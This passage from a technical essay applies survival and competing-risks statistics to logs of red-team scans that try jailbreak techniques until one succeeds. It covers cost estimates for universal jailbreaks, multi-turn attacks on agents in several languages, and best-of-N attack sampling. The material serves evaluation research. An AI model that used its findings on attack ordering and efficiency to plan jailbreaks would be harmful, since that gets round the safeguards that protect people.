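Suppose a technique succeeds on the first query for 50 of 100 requests and never succeeds on the others. If each query counts as one unit and the limit is ten queries per request, the technique uses 50 units on the first group and 500 on the second, an average of 5.5 per request. A technique that never succeeds uses ten per request. Two techniques with the same query limit can therefore be at different points on the horizontal axis only because one succeeds sooner.

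This is the right estimate of the units used by an attacker who stops after succeeding. In this example, though, the amount to set aside for a difficult request is ten units, and each win takes 11. The height of the curve may also partly reflect repeated sampling. In one run that Ehghaghi and colleagues describe, a template failed on the second query and succeeded when the attack happened to select it again on the tenth.

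Each attack in their study ran on every request, so no other attack's success could remove the easy ones. A team that measured queries per win in a scan with several techniques would not have this protection. In the invented scan, B uses 2,000 queries to get 40 wins when it runs alone, or 50 queries per win. When it runs after A, it uses 1,400 queries to get 16 wins, or about 88 per win. B seems to need 75% more queries per win because A has already won many of the easy objectives.

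Outsiders can add up what they pay to use a closed model, even though they can't count the operations inside it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of finding one *universal jailbreak*, defined as an attack that works on at least 75% of the requests in a subject area. A hypothetical attacker takes candidate attacks in random order and tests each on eight requests. If a candidate works on at least half of them, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, and stops at the first candidate that passes.

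The estimates depend heavily on this procedure. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost is $307 for chemical weapons and $316 for explosives. If the attacker skips the short test and runs all the same candidates on all 103 requests, the costs rise to about $3,300 and $1,900. Jailbreaks for chemical weapons go from slightly cheaper than those for explosives to about 70% more expensive. The ranking of models is more stable. xAI's Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break than Gemini under both procedures in all four areas where the study found universal jailbreaks.

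## Computing hazards and cumulative incidence from the log

In the A-first scan, B has the first success on 16 of the 100 objectives. This 16% is B's *cumulative incidence*, the probability that B has produced the first success by a given step. Counting successes is enough to find it only if no run ends early. When some do, as on objective 63, where the money ran out before B's turn, the usual solution is to work through the log one step at a time, using only the objectives still under attack at each step.

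### One row for each objective and step

The first job is to rearrange the log so that each row covers one step against one objective. *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* (2022) calls this the person-period format, because in medicine each row covers one person in one period. The table also needs a column for each technique, with a 1 if that technique had the first success at that step and a 0 if not. Four objectives from the invented scan look like this:

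| Objective | Step | Technique run | First success by A | First success by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 42 | 1 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 42 | 2 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 63 | 1 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 91 | 1 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 91 | 2 | B | 0 | 0 |

Objectives 17 and 63 each have one row, but only objective 17's row contains a 1, because the run on objective 63 is censored. The table omits objective 88, where A's try broke off, because an analyst has to decide separately how to handle broken tries.

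### Hazard, survival and incidence

The *risk set* at step s contains the objectives that no technique has succeeded on yet and that are still under attack just before s. Let n(s) be the number of objectives in this set, and d_k(s) the number on which technique k has the first success at step s.

Meir and Gorfine (2023), in *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization*, define the *cause-specific hazard* as the probability that an event of a given type happens at a given time, if no event of any type has happened before. For a red-team log, the estimate is

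h_k(s) = d_k(s) / n(s)

*Overall survival*, S(t), is the probability that an objective has withstood every technique up to and including step t. An objective survives two steps only if it survives the first and then the second, so the probabilities multiply:

S(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)]

Here h(s) is the sum of all the techniques' hazards at step s, and S(0) is 1, since nothing has happened before the first step.

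Technique k can have the first success at step s only if the objective has survived the s − 1 earlier steps. Adding up these chances gives the cumulative incidence:

F_k(t) = S(0) × h_k(1) + S(1) × h_k(2) + … + S(t − 1) × h_k(t)

*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) describes how to calculate cumulative incidence in two stages. The first finds overall survival, treating every kind of event alike. The second multiplies the hazard for the event of interest at each time by the overall survival just before that time, and adds up the results.

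In the table above, the risk set at step 1 has four objectives. A succeeds on one of them, so its hazard is 1/4 and overall survival is 3/4. The risk set at step 2 has only objectives 42 and 91, and B succeeds on one, so its hazard is 1/2. B's cumulative incidence by step 2 is therefore 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%.

Counting B's result as one success in four objectives, or 25%, treats objective 63 as though B had run there and failed. The hazard calculation assumes that B would have done as well on objective 63 as on the two objectives it reached after A failed. This assumption is reasonable if the money ran out at an arbitrary point, but not if the operator stopped the runs that looked least promising.

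When no run ends early, counting and the formula give the same answer, because S(s − 1) is the risk set at step s divided by the number of objectives. They also agree when every objective has the same cap on tries, as long as t isn't beyond the cap. An analyst with a complete log can therefore find the incidence without hazards, but hazards help explain it.

Most survival software assumes that time is continuous and that two events rarely coincide, but a scan can have hundreds of successes at step 1. Meir and Gorfine simulated 2,000 subjects with nine possible event times and two competing events. The standard method's estimates of the underlying hazards were substantially biased under all three of the usual corrections for ties. Their discrete-time method was almost unbiased. A team that only wants the quantities above can calculate them in a spreadsheet.

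### Two families attacking in every round

Suppose a different scan attacks 1,000 objectives with two new families, C and D, and gives both a chance in every round, so the schedule doesn't affect the results. In each round, C has the first success on 10% of the risk set and D on 20%, so their hazards are 0.10 and 0.20.

| Round | Risk set | First successes by C | First successes by D | Objectives left |
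|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 700 |
| 2 | 700 | 70 | 140 | 490 |
| 3 | 490 | 49 | 98 | 343 |

After three rounds, the cumulative incidence is 21.9% for C and 43.8% for D. Together they have won 65.7% of the objectives.

The *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, the best-known tool in survival analysis, was designed for a single kind of event and uses only that event's hazard in the product formula for S(t). An analyst might apply it to C alone and treat every objective that D wins as censored. C's hazard is 0.10 in each round, so the estimated survival after three rounds is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, and one minus this is 27.1%. The same calculation for D gives 48.8%. The two estimates sum to 75.9%, well above the 65.7% of objectives that the scan actually won. After five rounds, they would sum to 108%.

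The error arises because Kaplan–Meier assumes that censored objectives go on facing C with the same hazard as the objectives still in the risk set. That assumption fails once D has succeeded on an objective, because C can no longer have the first success there. It is reasonable when a run ended early for an unrelated reason, since C might have succeeded later. Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis (2026), in *The Loss or the Architecture?*, explain that treating the other causes as censoring estimates the risk in a world without those causes, which overstates the risk in the real one. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (2016) recommends the cumulative incidence over one minus Kaplan–Meier, which it describes as biased upward.

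Kaplan–Meier overstates risk by an amount that depends on how often the competing event happens, so it can distort comparisons between groups. Bolch, Chu and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse probability of treatment-weighted competing risks analysis*, studied urinary complications in older men, with death as the competing event. Among 144,816 men without prostate cancer, 31% died during the study, and the ten-year risk of a complication was 16.1% by Kaplan–Meier but 12.1% by cumulative incidence. Among 1,557 men treated with both surgery and radiotherapy, only 10% died, and the two figures were much closer, at 37.8% and 36.2%. The treated men's risk was therefore 2.3 times that of the men without cancer by Kaplan–Meier, but 3.0 times by cumulative incidence.

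Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 50 studies from leading medical journals in populations where competing events were likely. Of these, 24 used Kaplan–Meier in this way and only two explicitly used cumulative incidence instead.

Cumulative incidence is the right measure of what the scan will report, but C's incidence depends on D's hazard as well as its own. If the developer repairs the model so that D's hazard falls from 0.20 to 0.05, C's incidence after three rounds rises from 21.9% to 25.7%, although C's hazard is still 0.10. This is because 85% of the objectives, instead of 70%, remain open to C in the second round, and the difference is larger in the third.

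An event's incidence can rise even when its hazard falls. Koller and colleagues describe an imaginary trial in which the hazard of death is 1 for lung cancer and 0.5 for all other causes. One treatment cuts the lung cancer hazard by 40% and the hazard for other causes by 20%. If the trial goes on long enough, the share of patients who die of other causes rises from 33% to 40%, because fewer of them die of lung cancer first.

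A technique's hazard can also depend on a rival's strength. In the A-first scan, a patch that blocks A would raise B's hazard at step 2 from 23% to 40%, because it changes B's risk set. C's hazard stayed at 0.10 in the example only by assumption.

### When each step runs one technique

Most scans that stop at the first success run one technique per step, unlike the scan with C and D. A technique's hazard then depends on how often the schedule selects it as well as on how well it works:

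h_k(s) = (share of the risk set given technique k at step s) × (k's wins per try at step s)

This adds one number, m, to the earlier definition. If the scan runs k on m of the n objectives in the risk set and k succeeds on d of them, then d/n = (m/n) × (d/m).

The first factor can easily dominate. If two techniques both succeed on 20% of their tries, but the schedule gives one of them 90% of the risk set and the other 10%, their hazards are 18% and 2%. This ninefold difference comes entirely from the schedule, so anyone publishing hazards from this kind of scan should report both factors.

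In the running example, suppose the team balances the schedule by running A first on 50 of the 100 objectives and B first on the other 50, with 25 easy objectives in each half.

| Step | Technique | Share of the risk set | Wins per try | Hazard | Survival before the step | Added to incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 50 of 100 | 15 of 50 (30%) | 15.0% | 100% | 15 points |
| 1 | B | 50 of 100 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20.0% | 100% | 20 points |
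| 2 | A | 30 of 65 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 4.6% | 65% | 3 points |
| 2 | B | 35 of 65 | 8 of 35 (23%) | 12.3% | 65% | 8 points |

By step 2, A's cumulative incidence is 18% and B's is 28%. The ranking and the gap of ten percentage points are correct, but both figures are 12 points below the stand-alone success rates of 30% and 40%. This is because each technique now gets credit for only half of the 24 objectives on which both would succeed.

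With the other technique's successes censored, one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 18.9% for A and 29.8% for B. These differ from the stand-alone rates because they still depend on the schedule. The calculation for A removes B's successes but doesn't replace B's tries with tries of A.

In the A-first scan, B's hazard is 0 at step 1 and 16/70 at step 2. One minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate is therefore 23%, the same as B's wins per try.

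Koller and colleagues point out that such estimates are valid only if the times to the different events are independent, an assumption that nobody can test with the data and that is often unrealistic. The assumption fails in the invented scan, where the same objectives are easy for both A and B.

### Allowing for differences between objectives

A team may also want to know whether a technique works better on some kinds of objective, such as those about fraud. Regression can estimate this from the rearranged log. Meir and Gorfine mainly use a model in which

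log( h_k(s) / [1 − h_k(s)] ) = a_k(s) + b_k × x

The term a_k(s) lets technique k have a different underlying hazard at every step. If x is 1 for fraud objectives and 0 for others, b_k measures how much the odds of a first success by k differ between the two groups. With several features, each has its own coefficient.

An analyst can fit this model with a separate ordinary logistic regression for each technique, using technique k's column of zeros and ones as the outcome. Meir and Gorfine credit Lee and colleagues with showing that these regressions and their usual standard errors are valid even though a subject can have many rows. Separate regressions are simpler than fitting all the techniques together but may be a little less precise. *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* describes the joint alternative, a multinomial regression in which each row has one of several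 outcomes, here "won by A", "won by B" or "not won".

When each step runs only one technique, it is better to fit technique k's regression only to the rows where k ran, so that the model estimates the chance that a try of k succeeds. If the analyst includes all the rows, a schedule that often uses persuasion on fraud objectives will make persuasion look especially effective on those objectives.

Similar models have appeared in research on language models, but for a single kind of event, so they don't need to attribute each event to one of several competing techniques. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* fits a logistic regression, with a separate term for each step, to data with one row per agent and step. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which studies how language models hold up under adversarial conversation, compares three families of survival model.

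### Two hazard ratios that answer different questions

Researchers often compare two groups using a *hazard ratio*, the hazard in one group divided by the hazard in the other. The groups could be two versions of a model under the same scan. When techniques compete, there are two kinds of hazard ratio, which can lead to different conclusions.

In the scan with C and D, the repair cut D's hazard to 0.05. C's cause-specific hazard was 0.10 before and after the repair, so its hazard ratio is 1 in every round. But C's cumulative incidence rose, and a manager who has to plan for C's successes would want the comparison to show that.

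In 1999, Fine and Gray proposed a model that compares incidences directly. It uses the *subdistribution hazard*, which for C is the number of objectives C wins in the current round divided by the number C had not won before it. The denominator includes objectives that D has already won, even though C can no longer have the first success on them.

| Round | C's subdistribution hazard before the repair | After the repair | Ratio |
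|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 1.0 |
| 2 | 70 of 900 (7.8%) | 85 of 900 (9.4%) | 1.2 |
| 3 | 49 of 830 (5.9%) | 72 of 815 (8.9%) | 1.5 |

In *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020) acknowledge that many people find this denominator unnatural. They show that the subdistribution hazard is the cause-specific hazard multiplied by a *reduction factor*, the proportion of the enlarged risk set that is actually still at risk. In round 2 before the repair, this factor is 700/900, so the subdistribution hazard is 0.10 × 700/900, or the 7.8% in the table.

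The enlarged risk set is useful because the incidence can be calculated directly from the subdistribution hazards. Before the repair, the number of objectives that C hasn't won falls from 1,000 to 900, then 830, then 781, so C wins 219. The model is also easy to set up when no run ends early. After D wins an objective, the analyst keeps it in the data until the end of the scan and treats it as one that C never wins.

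The Fine–Gray model normally assumes that the ratio of subdistribution hazards between two groups is constant over time. In the table, that ratio rises from 1.0 to 1.5. Putter and colleagues note that cause-specific and subdistribution hazards typically can't both have constant ratios, so an analyst who fits both models to the same log should expect at least one of them to be an approximation.

The two ratios can point in opposite directions. Tanaka (2024), in *Rare Event Approximation Between Subdistribution Hazard Ratio and Cause-specific Hazard Ratio*, discusses 2,973 young people who had stem cell transplants for leukaemia. The subdistribution hazard ratio for relapse was 0.96 for adolescents and young adults compared with children, which suggests slightly fewer relapses. But the cause-specific ratio was 1.11, which suggests a higher risk of relapse among those who could still relapse.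 Tanaka attributes the apparent advantage to the older group's lower overall survival, which was 54% after five years compared with 58% for children.

The choice may matter little when overall survival is nearly the same in both groups. Tanaka also examines a trial of a cholesterol drug in which five-year survival was 86% with the drug and 87% without it. The two hazard ratios for death from cardiovascular disease were 0.64 and 0.66.

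Koller and colleagues recommend cause-specific hazards for studying what causes an event and cumulative incidence for predicting how often it will happen. For a red team, the cause-specific ratio better indicates whether a repair made C more or less likely to win an objective that hasn't yet been won, at least if the mix of objectives in the risk set is similar in both scans. The subdistribution ratio shows whether C will win a larger or smaller share of all objectives. Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, goes further, arguing that subdistribution hazards aren't valid for causal inference and can be completely misleading.

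A team comparing families has another reason to be cautious about Fine–Gray models, because it would have to fit one to each family. Austin, Steyerberg and Putter (2021) prove in *Fine-Gray subdistribution hazard models to simultaneously estimate the absolute risk* that the predicted probabilities from such models can sum to more than 1. *Why you should avoid using multiple Fine–Gray models* reports that this happened for 5% of patients in data on cardiovascular and other deaths. This happens partly because the assumption of constant ratios must fail in at least one of the models. A team with only a few groups to compare can avoid the problem by calculating each family's cumulative incidence in each group.

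### STING's discovery curves and language comparisons

*Helpful to a Fault*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies survival analysis to a real red-team scan that stops at the first success. Its tool, STING, tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks over a conversation. One model plans a strategy and breaks the task into phases. A second model sends messages to the target, while two judges check for refusals and decide whether each phase is complete. A strategy succeeds when the target completes every phase.

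The study uses 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark, each worded in four ways, for a total of 176 objectives. STING tries up to ten strategies on each objective, with up to ten turns per strategy, and stops at the first success. The study tests three models from 2025 (Qwen3-Next, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash) in English and six other languages, and two more models in English only.

A *discovery curve* shows the share of objectives won within the first *s* strategies. It equals 1 − S(s), the combined cumulative incidence of all strategies tried so far. The study estimates it with Kaplan–Meier, which is appropriate because there is only one kind of event, a first success by any strategy. All censoring happens after the tenth strategy, so the curve matches the share found by simple counting.

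The study also condenses each curve into one number, the *restricted mean jailbreak discovery*, by adding up its heights:

RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10)

Dis(s) is the share of objectives won up to and including strategy s. If a scan wins 60% of objectives on the first strategy and none afterwards, the score is 6.0. If it wins the same 60% only on the tenth strategy, the score is 0.6. Of two scans with the same final success rate, the one that needs fewer strategies to reach it therefore scores higher. In the invented scan, both orders win 46 objectives, but the equivalent score over two steps is 0.76 with A first and 0.86 with B first.

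Replacing the combined curve with each family's cumulative incidence splits the same sum between families. For C and D over three rounds, before the repair, the total of 1.47 divides into 0.49 for C and 0.98 for D. *Helpful to a Fault* doesn't need this split because it doesn't assign its strategies to competing families.

The study compares languages using a *Cox model*, which assumes that a language multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every strategy number. The model is *stratified* by harmful intent, so each intent has its own underlying hazard. It compares Telugu and English attacks on the same intent, never an easy intent in one language with a hard intent in another. An intent for which no attack succeeds in any language contributes nothing to the estimate.

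| Target | Languages that differ clearly from English | 95% interval for the hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | Hindi | 0.62–0.98 |
| Qwen3-Next | Telugu | 0.44–0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | French | 1.04–1.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Ukrainian | 1.11–1.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Urdu | 1.18–2.08 |

A ratio below 1 means each strategy is less likely to succeed than in English. None of the six languages clearly differed from English on GPT-5.1. With 18 comparisons, we would expect about one interval to exclude 1 by chance even if language made no difference. The results closest to 1, such as French on Gemini, are therefore weak evidence, but the result for Telugu on Qwen3-Next is much stronger.

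Even so, attacks in Telugu eventually succeeded on 80% of objectives against Qwen3-Next, compared with 85% in English. The gap can be this small despite a hazard ratio far below 1 because the attacks can try up to ten strategies on each objective. If each strategy has a 50% chance of success on some objective in English and a 29% chance in Telugu, the probability of at least one success in ten tries is 99.9% in English and still about 97% in Telugu. The hazard ratio reflects how quickly the attacks succeed, which the final success rate largely hides.

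The researchers read the conversations and attribute the Hindi and Telugu results mainly to imperfect use of tools. The target often called the right tools but didn't produce what the harmful request asked for. AgentHarm's own score, which gives credit for partial progress, was slightly higher for Telugu (74) than for English (73). The lower ratio therefore also doesn't show that the model was more cautious in Telugu.

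These hazard ratios compare separate runs. STING attacked every objective in English and again in Telugu, whether or not the English attack had succeeded. The language results are therefore stand-alone success rates, although within each run STING still stopped trying strategies on an objective once one succeeded.

If a single scan had tried the languages one after another, their order would have mattered, as it does for techniques. Against GPT-5.1, Hindi succeeded on 53% of objectives, more than any other language, and at least one of the seven languages succeeded on 77%. Ukrainian succeeded on 51%. If Ukrainian had gone first and the outcomes had been the same, Hindi's cumulative incidence could have been at most 27%.

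## What an existing log can and cannot reveal

Hazards and cumulative incidence describe the scan that produced them. A team that inherits a log from a scan that tried A first often wants B's stand-alone success rate instead, but the log has no result for B on the 30 objectives where A succeeded, all of them easy. To estimate that rate, an analyst has to know or assume how those objectives differ from the ones where A failed.

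### Easy objectives leave first

This selection occurs even when a scan repeats the same attack without changing it. Suppose that in a separate set of 100 objectives, each try succeeds with probability 0.5 on 50 objectives and 0.02 on the other 50. The scan stops working on an objective once a try succeeds.

| Try | Easy objectives left | Hard objectives left | Expected successes | Pooled hazard |
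|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 25 | 49 | 13.5 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 48 | 7.2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 47.1 | 4.1 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 41.7 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

The pooled hazard falls by more than half between the first try and the third, although no objective becomes harder. It is an average of 0.5 for easy objectives and 0.02 for hard ones, weighted by how many of each kind remain. Easy objectives make up half of those remaining at the first try, 34% at the second and 21% at the third.

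If the repeats were different techniques that all had these same chances, the technique in first position would succeed in 26% of its tries and the one in third position in 12%. The log would make the first look more than twice as effective as the third, even though they are equally effective.

If each objective's chance of success stays constant, the pooled hazard can't rise from one try to the next, except by luck. It stays level if all the objectives are equally difficult and falls if they aren't. A falling hazard is therefore not evidence that a target becomes more resistant under attack.

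### Ten identical tries on three small models

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, provides real data of this kind. The study sent 60 harmful requests, 20 from each of three categories, word for word to three small open models. It repeated each request up to ten times, in fresh conversations, and stopped at the first success.

| Target | Won within ten tries | Unbroken after five tries | Unbroken after ten tries | Reported median tries to success |
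|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 52% | 57% | 48% | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10% | 92% | 90% | 2 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 7% | 97% | 93% | 6 |

A statistical comparison of the survival curves confirms that Phi-3 Mini is the weakest of the three. The other two don't differ detectably.

The hazard for Phi-3 Mini falls over the ten tries. Little can be concluded from any single try, but the survival figures imply an average hazard of about 11% per try over the first five and 3% over the last five. Topol describes tries 1 to 6 as a "vulnerability window" in which the model's guardrails weaken, and suggests closer monitoring or resetting the conversation during those tries.

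The model is unlikely to have weakened between the first try and the sixth, because each try sent the same message in a fresh conversation with no record of the earlier ones. Resetting the conversation wouldn't help, because the experiment already did that.

Differences between the requests are enough to explain the pattern. Phi-3 Mini complied with 80% of the misinformation requests within ten tries but only 25% of those about illegal activities. Misinformation accounted for 20 of the 60 requests at the start, but five of the 34 that Phi-3 Mini had not complied with after five tries. A simple model in which 54% of requests have a constant 28% chance of success per try, and the rest have none, reproduces both survival figures for Phi-3 Mini. In this model, about half of the successes come in the first two tries, consistent with the reported median.

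That median is itself misleading. According to the study, the medians come from the Kaplan–Meier curves, where the median is the first try by which at least half of the requests have been broken. For Llama, 90% of requests were still unbroken after ten tries, so the curve has no median within the experiment. For Phi-3 Mini, 57% were unbroken after five tries and 48% after ten, so the median must lie between six and ten. The reported values of 2 make sense only as medians among the requests that the attack eventually broke.

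Excluding requests the attack never broke gives Llama and Phi-3 Mini the same median, although the attack succeeded on five times as many requests on Phi-3 Mini. It also leaves some medians based on very little data. Topol contrasts a median of 1 for Phi-3 Mini on misinformation with 7 for Llama and 8 for Qwen, but Llama's median comes from one request and Qwen's from three.

### Modelling the spread of difficulty

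Real requests vary more gradually than the two groups of objectives in the example. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that each request has its own constant chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β and mean α / (α + β). *Best-of-N sampling* allows up to N attempts at a request and needs only one to succeed.

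The Beta distribution has a convenient property here. Among requests that have withstood s − 1 attempts, the chances of success again follow a Beta distribution, with β larger by s − 1. The pooled hazard at attempt s is therefore

h(s) = α / (α + β + s − 1)

Feng and colleagues ran three attacks on 159 requests, with 10,000 attempts per request. Their fitted parameters for GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, give these hazards:

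| Attack | α | β | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text added by a trained model | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 10% | 1.7% |
| Random changes to spelling and capitals | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 11% | 3.2% |
| Rewriting by a reasoning model | 0.99 | 3.94 | 20% | 17% | 7.1% |

The attack that adds text has the highest hazard at the first attempt and the lowest at the tenth. It works almost every time on some requests and almost never on many others, so the requests left after a few attempts are mostly ones on which it rarely works. Random spelling changes have a lower hazard at the first attempt but overtake it in total successes at 15 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

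Feng and colleagues used the model to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts per request from only 100, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The simpler method of using each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success was off by 12 points. It gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a zero chance of ever succeeding.

A log that stops at the first success can also yield α and β if it repeats the same attack. Under the formula above, 1/h(s) rises by 1/α with every attempt, so two hazards are enough to calculate both parameters. But these estimates depend on the Beta shape being right. For Phi-3 Mini, a Beta distribution with α of about 0.25 and β of about 0.86 fits the survival figures after five and ten tries as well as the two-group model does. After 100 tries, however, the Beta model predicts that the attack would have succeeded on 72% of the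 requests, while the two-group model predicts 54%.

Feng and colleagues tested the Beta shape on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. Nine passed, one was marginal and two failed. In the combinations that didn't pass, more requests than expected tended to have success chances close to 0 or 1. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* for a roughly log-normal distribution instead, in which extremely resistant requests are rarer. This model predicted the results of 10,000 attempts from up to 100 more accurately than the Beta model did on both targets compared. On one target, the two models were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so a scan capped at ten tries is very unlikely to distinguish them.

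Biroli also shows that leaving unbroken requests out of the analysis inflates the estimated success rate. When the calculation drops requests with too few successes to fit individually, the typical estimated chance of success per attempt on Llama 3.1 8B roughly doubles, from 6% to 13%.

An objective's difficulty also depends on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, with 100 responses to each unchanged request, every request had at least one success when the judge looked for keywords, but only half did when a language model judged the content. An estimate of difficulty from an old scan may therefore not carry over to a scan with a different judge.

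### Why hazard ratios drift

Selection also distorts comparisons between two versions of a model. If the developer released a patch that halved the chance of success on every objective in the earlier example, the chances would fall from 0.5 and 0.02 to 0.25 and 0.01.

| Try | Hazard before the patch | Hazard after the patch | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 13.0% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 18.2% | 11.3% | 0.62 |
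| 3 | 11.9% | 9.8% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 7.6% | 8.3% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 5.0% | 6.9% | 1.38 |

At every try, the attack is half as likely to achieve each objective on the patched model as on the original, yet from the fourth try the patched model appears more vulnerable. By then the attack has achieved nearly all the easy objectives on the original model, while more than 20 of them remain on the patched one, so the two risk sets no longer contain the same mix of objectives.

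Hernán made this argument about medical trials in his 2010 commentary "Hazards of hazard ratios". Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but the most susceptible patients drop out faster from the group with the higher hazard. His example was a hormone therapy trial in which the yearly hazard ratio fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years. A treatment that was harmful throughout could produce this fall.

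Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, recommend comparing survival instead of hazard ratios, because survival is measured over everyone who entered the trial. In the patch example, the attack succeeds on 53% of objectives within five tries before the patch and 41% after it, so comparing these figures correctly shows that the patched model is more resistant. For the same reason, discovery curves are a better main result for a red-team comparison than hazard ratios.

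Other statisticians think the danger is exaggerated. In *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (2025), Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues simulated trials of a treatment that doubles the hazard. Half of the patients were more susceptible for an unmeasured reason. When these patients had five times the hazard of the others, the estimated effect (the logarithm of the hazard ratio) was 18% too small. At 25 times, it was 58% too small, and some of the yearly ratios wrongly suggested a benefit. Abrahamowicz and colleagues note that epidemiologists almost never report differences of 15-fold or more, and that the confidence interval around Hernán's 0.70 ran from 0.42 to 1.14, so the later benefit may not have been real.

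Large differences are much easier to find among harmful requests. In Biroli's estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, a request one standard deviation easier than average is about 44 times as likely to succeed as one that is one standard deviation harder than average. The figure is about 34 for the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct but only about three for the 3B version, where a hazard ratio should have little bias. The bias should also be small when successes are rare. In the simulations of Abrahamowicz and colleagues, the bias in yearly estimates never exceeded 18% when fewer than 15% of participants had the event, even with a tenfold difference in susceptibility.

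*Helpful to a Fault* reduces the problem by comparing languages within the same harmful intent, but the four wordings of an intent may also differ in difficulty. Against GPT-5.1, the English attacks succeeded on 50% of objectives whose wording didn't name the tools to use and 39% of those that did (each with a margin of error of about ten points). If attacks in the more effective language succeed on the easier wordings first, the estimated hazard ratios will be a little too close to 1. The published ratio may therefore somewhat understate the gap between Telugu and English on Qwen3-Next.

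### When to trust wins per try

A technique's wins per try match its stand-alone rate, apart from chance, if there is no carry-over and the outcomes of different techniques on the same objective are independent. Independence means that knowing A failed on an objective doesn't help predict whether B would succeed there. The invented scan has no carry-over, but its outcomes aren't independent, because A's failure is a sign that an objective is hard.

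The techniques' outcomes only need to be independent among objectives that are alike on whatever the analyst adjusts for. In the invented scan, A and B are independent by construction within the easy group, and B succeeds on 16 of the 20 easy objectives it is tried on, matching its true rate of 80% for that group. B must also be tried on some objectives of each kind. If A succeeded on every easy objective, B would never be tried on them, and no adjustment could recover its success rate there.

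Researchers who study web search rely on the same assumption. In the *cascade model* of search clicks, a user reads a list of results from the top, clicks on the first attractive one and ignores the rest. *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models* (2017) credits this model to Craswell and colleagues (2008). If result i attracts users with probability w(i), the probability that a user reads as far as position k is

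[1 − w(1)] × [1 − w(2)] × … × [1 − w(k − 1)]

A click log therefore has the same gaps as a scan that stops at the first success. *Cascading bandits* are algorithms that learn from such a log which results to show. *Cascading Bandits* (2015) explains that the results above the click did not attract the user, while it is unknown whether those below it would have. The algorithm can estimate each result's attractiveness by dividing its clicks by the number of times users read it, which is equivalent to wins per try.

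This works because each result attracts the user "independently of the other items", as *Cascading Bandits for Large-Scale Recommendation Problems* (2016) states. For the A-first scan, the cascade model would predict 28 first successes for B, but B actually had 16.

The assumption also affects which techniques an algorithm selects. In the cascade model, the best list of a given length contains the results that are most attractive individually. A team that chose two techniques this way from A, B and the near-copy of B described earlier would take B and its near-copy and win 40 objectives, compared with 46 for A and B.

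Logs of both orders allow a test for independence that a log with one fixed order does not. If independence holds and there is no carry-over, B's success rate per try should be about the same whether it goes first or second. In the invented scan, the rate is 40% when B goes first and 23% when it goes second, which rules out the cascade model.

### Why the log can't test independence

A model with independent techniques can fit an A-first log perfectly whether or not the techniques are actually independent. In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) proved that for any record of when the first event happened and what caused it, some model with independent causes produces exactly that record. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent, though researchers sometimes took it as confirmation.

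In the A-first log, A succeeded on 30 objectives, B on 16 and neither on 54. Many different pairs of techniques would produce these counts on average.

| Both would win | Only A would win | Only B would win | Neither would win | B's stand-alone rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 16 | 54 | 16% |
| 7 | 23 | 16 | 54 | 23% |
| 24 | 6 | 16 | 54 | 40% |
| 30 | 0 | 16 | 54 | 46% |

The row with an overlap of seven is the independent model, and the row with 24 is the true one in this example, but the log fits every row equally well. Scanning a million objectives would give more precise estimates of the same three shares but still not reveal the overlap.

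Wrongly assuming independence can cause a large error. Tsiatis gives an example with two causes of death, in which the true chance of surviving the first cause to age t, if it were the only one, is e^(−0.1t). With the stronger of two degrees of dependence between the causes, an analyst who assumed independence would fit the data exactly but calculate this chance as e^(−0.1t − 0.05t²). At t = 4, the analyst would get 30%, when the true chance is 67%.

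### Bounds that need no assumption about difficulty

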